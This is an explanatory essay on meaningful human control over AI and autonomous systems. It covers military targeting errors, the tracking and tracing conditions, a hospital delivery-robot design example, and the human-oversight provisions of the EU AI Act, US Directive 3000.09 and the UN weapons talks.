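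Approvers may also have more to fear from delay than from error. A commander knows immediately that a strike is late, but may never learn that it hit the wrong building. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an officer receives 1 unit of blame for wrongly holding a strike and 20 for approving a wrong one that is later discovered, but only one wrong strike in 20 is discovered. The expected blame for approving a wrong strike is then also 1, so an officer who wants to avoid blame will hold a strike only if it is more likely to be wrong than right. If every wrong strike were discovered, the same officer would hold any strike with more than about a 5% chance of being wrong.

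Nobody has measured these incentives among the officers who approved strikes on Iran. But the Pentagon has made clear that it generally considers slow AI adoption a bigger risk than imperfectly aligned AI (The Decoder, *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*). Feldstein thinks leaders have confused the number of targets struck with progress towards winning.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a person or a machine decides. Checking the results of strikes would reveal a larger share of errors, giving approvers a reason to review targets more carefully. It would also show how often Maven and its users are wrong, which the public cannot now judge.

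### People also kill by mistake

These errors would still occur without the machine. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's combat computer had correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The Navy's investigation suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had led them to distort what their displays showed. The crew might have held fire if they had trusted the computer's altitude reading.

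*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a smaller error from a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, and Ramos's snipers and machine-gunners both reported movement. He gave permission to shoot, and his platoon fired on the wrong location. Two American soldiers were wounded. Ramos thinks that software that compared the reports and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he still opposes letting a machine decide in close combat, where enemies hide among civilians.

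Albergotti's sources make a similar case about Minab. They say people built the target list and failed to update it, and that a machine could have compared satellite images or found the school through a simple internet search. Reuters found the school in business listings. Albergotti's article came out before the September reports that staff had relied too much on Maven, so its claim that humans and not AI were to blame now looks too simple, but its point about stale data holds either way.

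Faster systems can also save lives. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that AI cut the time to get intelligence about threats to American aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A rule that made every use of AI wait for human review would remove that advantage in speed.

Pentagon data published in 2024, and repeated by Air Force Times, put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad conditions such as poor weather. Software has improved greatly since then. The comparison also has little bearing on Minab, where the building's location in the database was correct and the mistake was about its use.

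### Using machine checks to direct human attention

Armed forces could use software to look for reasons not to strike, as well as for targets. Lewis says militaries rarely ask for such features, so companies don't build them. The software would compare the age of each record with recent images, search public sources for schools and hospitals, and pass doubtful sites to a person.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. Fifteen of the errors come from stale records, and a careful person could see the other five on the screen. A quick approver catches three of those five, and one with more time catches four. A machine check finds ten of the 15 stale records, and a person who examines those sites confirms each error.

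| Arrangement | Wrong targets stopped | Wrong targets struck |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 20 |
| Quick approval of every target | 3 | 17 |
| Slower approval of every target | 4 | 16 |
| Machine check, human study of flagged sites, and quick approval of the rest | 13 | 7 |

Extra time helps little in this example because the approver has no new evidence. If the machine check also wrongly flags 5% of the 980 valid targets, people have 59 sites to study. At an hour each, this would take 59 hours, while studying every target as closely would take 1,000.

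Reviewers who get used to such a check may assume that any unflagged site is safe, as some staff reportedly did with Maven. Commanders would need to tell reviewers which sources the software had searched and how recent those sources were, and have people study a random sample of unflagged sites.

The reviewer also needs the authority to act on doubt. Petrov could not prove that the alarm was false, and a reviewer who sees coloured walls and a football pitch can't prove that a building is a school. If the reviewer has to prove it before taking the site off the list, the site will usually stay on it because of the old database entry. Because a building doesn't move, a commander can let one reviewer's doubt postpone the strike until somebody gets a new picture.

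## Meaningful human control as a design standard and a legal rule

An officer who approves a strike after checking it against the same faulty database that the targeting software used has the final say, but little control over what the weapon hits. That officer lacks what is usually called "meaningful human control". Campaigners introduced the phrase to restrict autonomous weapons, philosophers developed a theory of it, and engineers now apply it to cars, surgical robots and hiring software. Governments have written related requirements into laws and policies, though they disagree about how much control is enough and who must exercise it.

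### From a campaign to a theory

Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, when he urged the UK government to require such control over "individual attacks". Wood (2026) notes in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that the organisation at first did little to explain what this would involve.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to explain meaningful human control in a way designers could use. They started from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their actions. According to that theory, a person controls an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see that a neighbour outside needs help but be unable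 to leave the house, because the phobia doesn't respond to the reason for going. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons, but those reasons are another person's.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act. From this they derive two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

### Tracking and tracing

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. Whether it does depends on how it would behave if the situation were different. For example, an image classifier seemed to recognise wolves but was really detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs it had learned from had snow in the background. It gave right answers until it was shown a husky in the snow. Similarly, a targeting system tracks the presence of children only if it would detect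 them whenever they were there, and would then change its behaviour as the relevant people's reasons require.

Those people need not include the operator. A self-driving car should respond to the public's reasons for having traffic laws, even if a passenger in a hurry wants it to run a red light.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system both understands what it can do and recognizes that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. The condition fails if a weapon's programmers know its limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody is then in control, even though everyone acts in good faith. Reports about Minab describe a similar gap, in which Maven's users and its maker each treated the age of the data as the other's responsibility.

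Responsibility can also be traced to an earlier moment. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash when it happens, but is responsible for having chosen to drink and drive.

A system can meet both conditions and still do terrible things. A commander who uses a weapon for an unlawful attack, knowing that it can't distinguish civilians from soldiers, is in control of it and is guilty for that reason.

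### Why pressing "approve" can fail both conditions

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, mention a manager who has final authority over hiring but merely signs off on an AI system's recommendations. Suppose the system scores 200 applicants and sends the manager a list of ten. It has marked down a strong candidate for taking two years off to care for a parent, which the company would not want. The manager sees only the ten names and signs, and would have signed the same list if the candidate had been weak. The company's reasons therefore have no effect on the result, and tracking fails.

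Tracing also fails if the manager assumes the software company has tested for this kind of mistake, while the company assumes the manager reviews the applications. The manager could have rejected the list at any time, but had no information that would have prompted them to.

Lack of time can have the same effect as lack of information. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023) points out that armed forces use AI to assist people because a person would take too long to assemble a complete picture of the situation. The person who approves the AI's output therefore rarely has a complete picture.

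An organisation can check whether people's approval depends on the quality of a proposal by comparing how often they approve good and bad ones. If they approve 98% of the good proposals and 95% of the bad ones, quality hardly affects their decision. Programmers with approval fatigue can approve at rates like these even when they have the authority and knowledge to refuse.

### Control without a live operator

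A machine that nobody can stop might still be under control if people have limited it well enough in advance. In *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025) give the example of the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that attacks radars. A person gives it the signature of a particular type of radar and launches it. It then circles for up to two hours and attacks a matching radar by itself. Van Diggelen and colleagues consider the Harpy under human control if the person correctly foresaw the conditions it would meet. The time limit makes those conditions easier to foresee, as does keeping the weapon away from cities.

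Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Using it near a building site would be reckless, but it might be acceptable where there are no such vehicles, or at night when farmers have gone home. Whoever deploys it can also restrict its range, running time and the explosives it carries. Wood considers these restrictions a form of control because they make the weapon carry out a decision that a person has already made.

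Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that control doesn't require a live operator, but their standard is stricter. They argued in 2018 that the weapons of the time could not track the reasoning that the laws of war require, and they doubted that commanders would understand such weapons well enough. Wood objects that no law requires a weapon to respond to reasons, and compares such weapons to a thermostat. In Wood's example, an owner who forgets that a colleague with a medical condition is visiting and leaves the office too cold has used the thermostat carelessly, but has not lost control of it.

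Part of this disagreement is about what counts as part of the system. A thermostat doesn't track moral reasons on its own, but it does together with a thoughtful owner, because the owner would have turned it up. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include the operators in the system, which brings their view closer to Wood's than he suggests. The two views still differ on careless use, which Wood counts as control exercised badly and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could count as a loss of control, though the owner is to blame on either view.

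Control in advance depends on how well people predict what the system will encounter. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a drone that photographs a village on a route chosen to avoid sacred buildings. If a funeral procession crosses the route, the drone has no instructions for it, and the person who planned the flight has lost control when it matters. Shorter missions reduce this risk. If an unforeseen, morally important event occurred once every 50 hours on average, a two-hour flight would have about a 4% chance of encountering one, and a 24-hour flight about 38%.

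### Turning the conditions into requirements

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues translate tracking and tracing into four properties for engineers to work towards. One is that the system should have explicit boundaries, which cover what it ought to do as well as what it can do. Everyone knows that a hammer shouldn't be used to injure people, but the designers of an AI system have to write such limits down. Another is that the people and the system should have compatible representations of the situation. If a driver thinks the car is steering when the software has left the steering to the driver, the driver is in great danger.

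The third property concerns the balance between three things:

**Ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility**

People should have authority only over what they can control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. A driver who has the legal right to take over from an automated car but gets one second's warning has authority without the ability to use it. Blaming that driver for a crash also makes them responsible for something they couldn't control.

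The last property is a link between the machine's actions and human decisions. People who make a morally important decision about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for it. After an accident, investigators should be able to find the decisions that led to it, which requires a log.

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, extends meaningful human control to people far from the machine. The framework puts the machine and its user at the centre, sometimes with a remote supervisor. The designers, the people who train users, and the physical surroundings form the next layer, and regulators and society are further out. Each group can control the machine differently, and each needs a way to correct that control. Users improve through experience, manufacturers issue updates, and regulators change the rules. Calvert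 also recommends redundancy, so that control survives the failure of one person or component. He derived the framework from earlier research and did not test it on a working system, so it is more useful as a list of people to consider than as proof that a design is safe.

A designer also has to decide when people will exercise control. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe five patterns, illustrated here with a hospital delivery robot.

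| Pattern | What people need | The delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| One person directs the machine in real time | Situation awareness and a reliable connection | A dispatcher steers it round a spill |
| Several people direct it in real time | A shared picture of the situation | A dispatcher and a nurse agree on a new route |
| A person gives exact instructions in advance | An accurate forecast of conditions | It follows a fixed route every night |
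| A person sets a goal in advance | The same, plus an understanding of how the machine pursues goals | It finds its own way to operating theatre 3 |
| People and machine work as a team | Well-founded trust, and a machine capable of teamwork | It notices a delay and arranges a handover with a porter |

Designers need a good reason to move down the table, because each step makes the system harder to test and responsibility harder to assign. Good reasons include a poor connection, a pace that people can't match, or too many machines to direct one by one. Guiding a system by goals is especially demanding. Van Diggelen and colleagues discuss a fictional drone that uses a photograph to hunt a person, and conclude that its user couldn't foresee how it would treat lookalikes or bystanders. They thought AI was not yet capable of the teamwork in the bottom row, but that may already be out of date.

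### A hospital delivery robot

A hospital might use 12 robots to carry medicines, blood and laboratory samples. The robots choose their own routes, and one dispatcher watches them on a map and can reroute or pause them.

The hospital must first decide where the robots may operate. They can physically enter an isolation room, or take a lift that a team needs for a patient's bed, but they shouldn't do either. Nurses, porters and patients can help list such limits, and engineers can build most of them into the robots' map and the lift controls. Some limits are hard to program. For example, a robot may not recognise a grieving family in a corridor, so ward staff need a way to send it elsewhere.

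Each person's authority over a robot should depend on what they can see. The dispatcher sees the whole building but not the floor in front of each robot, so they should be able to change a route but not to order a robot forward when its sensors detect an obstacle. A nurse standing beside the robot can see the obstacle and should be able to stop the robot or push it aside. The hospital shouldn't hold the dispatcher responsible for a collision they couldn't have foreseen from the map.

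The dispatcher also needs enough time. If each robot asks for help twice an hour and each request takes 90 seconds, the dispatcher is busy for 36 minutes of every hour. A broken lift could triple the requests and create a backlog like the one in the San Francisco blackout, so the robots need a safe default. A robot carrying linen can wait in a bay, while one carrying blood for an operation should call a porter. Each request should include the cargo, the deadline, the possible routes and what the robot will do if it gets no reply.

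A log makes the dispatcher's decisions traceable. If a robot gets in the way of a resuscitation team because the dispatcher sent it past intensive care, investigators should be able to see who allowed robots into that corridor, what the map displayed and why the dispatcher chose that route. If the map doesn't show emergencies, the hospital should ask whether anyone knew this and accepted responsibility for it. If nobody did, the design failed the tracing condition before the dispatcher chose a route.

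Staged trials can test tracking. Engineers could send a robot down the same corridor several times, varying whether a bed is coming the other way and whether the robot is carrying linen or urgent blood. The robot should give way to the bed every time and ask for help sooner when it is carrying blood.

The hospital can also measure whether the dispatcher's changes help. For deliveries that aren't urgent, it could make a random half of the changes and ignore the rest. Suppose deliveries average 11 minutes in the 200 cases where it makes the change and 12.8 minutes in the 200 where it doesn't, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. Chance alone would produce a gap of more than a minute only about one time in 20, so the dispatcher is probably saving time. The hospital must not ignore safety interventions at random, but it can test those in drills, for example by simulating a blocked fire exit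 and recording whether the dispatcher notices.

### What the legal texts require

Lawmakers have mostly avoided the phrase "meaningful human control", and the words they chose instead differ in important ways.

| | EU AI Act, Article 14 | US Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | UN draft text (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key words | "effectively overseen by natural persons" | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | "context-appropriate human judgment and control" |
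| Covers | High-risk civilian AI | US autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Lethal autonomous weapons |
| Who exercises control | Overseers, while the system is in use | Commanders and operators | People responsible for the weapon's use, within a chain of command |
| Legal force | Binding law, not yet in application | Department policy | None |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them while they run. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system in a safe state. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. When an AI system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, two people must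 normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

These rules require much more than an "approve" button, and they come close to the balance of ability and authority that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend. But they mostly concern what overseers must be able to do. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a company could provide every required tool and still have an overseer who improves nothing.

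Article 14 of the EU's AI Act was due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The Act doesn't cover military systems.

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, refers to judgment instead of control and includes commanders as well as operators. A commander who chooses the area, the time and the type of target might exercise an "appropriate" level of judgment even if nobody is watching when the weapon fires. The directive doesn't define "appropriate", so the word can apply to both a missile defence that must react in seconds and a drone strike that officers plan for days. The directive is more specific about design. According to Wood, weapons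 must be understandable to trained operators, show their status clearly, and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Senior officials must also review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the department can waive this when there is an urgent military need.

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. In 2023 they told an expert group to draft the elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature", leaving open whether it would be legally binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes how the Dutch chair produced successive versions of a draft. In September 2025, 42 countries called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations,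 and a year later more than 70 did.

The draft keeps the idea of control but changes the wording. Wood thinks diplomats switched to "context-appropriate human judgment and control" because some states found the older phrase too political. But under the 2025 version, a weapon's effects should also be predictable, traceable and explainable to the people responsible for its use, which is close to the tracing condition.

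In October 2026, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed that states negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons and complete a draft by 2028, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other major military powers prevented agreement on this when the states met in Geneva in November. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. On 21 November, the conference instead gave the expert group two more years to write an international instrument and postponed deciding whether it will be binding until the drafting is finished.

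The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, but the consensus rule allows a single opponent to block such an agreement.

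After the American and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, China's account of the meeting said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Even if both governments keep to the agreement Bessent described, it sets a low standard, since an officer who approves every target without reading the file would meet it.

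### Whether the standard is too vague or too strict

Critics have faulted "meaningful human control" for being open to different interpretations. Calvert describes how these have moved further apart as more fields have adopted the term. A company can exploit this ambiguity by adding a stop button and announcing that its product is under human control.

Other legal standards started out equally vague. Courts have spent generations working out what "reasonable care" means for drivers, doctors and builders, and the standard is still in use. They could do this because injured people brought cases and judges explained their decisions in public. Military targeting produces few such cases, so meaningful human control is likely to stay vaguer for weapons than for cars or hiring software unless governments define it in more detail themselves.

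Wood mainly objects that some versions of the requirement are impossible to meet. If a person must control each attack, no weapon may select a target alone, and the requirement becomes a "ban in disguise". It would also prohibit missile defences that armed forces have used for decades, because no person can approve each interception in time. It might even rule out simple weapons that split into several warheads, since the person who fires them can't foresee exactly what will be under each one.

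The campaigners could answer that they have hardly hidden the ban. Wood himself quotes Human Rights Watch as saying that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee control over individual attacks. They could also exempt missile defences, which have a narrow task and usually don't target people, and keep the rule for attacks on people. But Wood is right that the argument would then be about which weapons to allow, and that the word "control" can't settle it.

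His alternative also has a weakness, because it assumes that governments act in good faith and that whoever deploys a weapon knows its limits and chooses the time and place accordingly. He defends the assumption by arguing that no rule would restrain a government acting in bad faith. But rules also have to work for well-meaning officers who are tired, rushed or misinformed, and limits set in advance give them no chance to correct a mistake after launch.

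### Whether oversight rules protect the public or the vendor

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found that they assign tasks which, according to the research, people mostly can't perform. He argues that the policies do harm, because the promise of oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm. When the algorithm harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an employee a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash.

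Green would still have people check algorithms, but he would make the agency show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports the form of oversight it proposes. The public should then be able to review this justification. For the hospital's robots, this would mean running the drills and the randomised test before telling patients that a dispatcher keeps them safe.

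Defenders of meaningful human control can accept nearly all of this. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also object to making the person in the loop a scapegoat. Their rule that responsibility must not exceed authority, nor authority exceed ability, is meant to prevent this. But the rule works only if somebody measures ability. An employer who assumes overseers can catch errors because the job description says so will keep blaming them when they don't. Green's demand for evidence would require that measurement, and a regulator could add this requirement to Article 14 by asking companies how many planted errors their overseers caught.

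Small organisations may not be able to afford such tests, and might give up useful software or human review as a result. A regulator could reduce the cost by letting the vendor test one design for many customers, as long as each customer then checks that its own staff have workloads and training similar to those in the vendor's test.

### Design decisions and the last-minute veto

Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* argues that operators have in some ways the least control of anyone involved with a weapon. Developers choose the training data and decide what the operator's screen will show. Commanders decide where to use the weapon, for how long and against what. By the time an operator considers a veto, these choices have largely determined what can go wrong and what the operator can notice.

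The delivery robots show why this is often true. An engineer who closes the isolation rooms on the map always keeps every robot out of them, whereas a dispatcher would have to notice each robot heading for one. The engineer can also take a week to decide and ask the infection-control team.

Some researchers would go further and replace most live control with certification. Calvert discusses Mary Cummings's argument that people make too many mistakes with automated weapons for human control to be a sufficient safeguard. Cummings, a former US Navy pilot who studies automation, would rather have authorities certify that a system performs certain tasks better than people do. Calvert replies that certification is itself a form of human control, since the person who certifies a system has to understand it and answer for it. But engineers have no established method for proving that a learning system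 will outperform people in untested conditions, so a certificate may overstate what is known about the system.

Another weakness of control at design time is that many people share it. A robot's behaviour may depend on a sensor supplier, a software team, a hospital manager and whoever drew the map, and each can blame the others. An operator's veto at least belongs to one person at one time. It also covers events the designers didn't foresee, such as a funeral procession in a drone's path. Giving up the veto is therefore riskier where conditions are less predictable.

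### Whether machines must always defer

If control meant that a person could overrule the machine at every moment, some of the most effective safety systems would violate it. Many aircraft have software that blocks commands that would take them outside safe limits. Pilots must also follow instructions from TCAS, the collision avoidance system, when they conflict with a controller's.

Tracking and tracing allow such exceptions, because neither requires the machine to follow the latest order. Pilots and passengers want to avoid a collision, and a machine that keeps to that aim through 30 seconds of confusion may respond to their reasons better than one that obeys the latest order. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's own discussion of collision avoidance, pilots defer to the system by default in a split-second emergency, but they also have a duty to check beforehand that it will let them do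 what they ought to do. Designers have a duty to make that check possible. Boeing made it impossible by leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the original MCAS would have failed this test even if its sensors had been reliable.

Article 14 leaves less obvious room for exceptions. It requires that overseers be able to override a system's output "in any particular situation", which, read literally, rules out a machine that humans cannot always override. But this and the article's other requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and a company could argue that a brief, well-tested exception is both. Aviation mostly has its own safety rules, so the first real dispute will probably concern something more ordinary, such as a factory robot that will not restart while its sensors detect a hand.

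The hospital's robots have an exception of this kind: they ignore the dispatcher's order to move when they detect an obstacle. People remain in control of this exception as long as the hospital chose the rule for a reason, the dispatcher knows about it, and someone can change it. If a robot mistook a shiny floor for an obstacle and stopped across a fire exit, a porter would need to be able to push it clear at once, and the engineers would need to be able to rewrite the rule afterwards.
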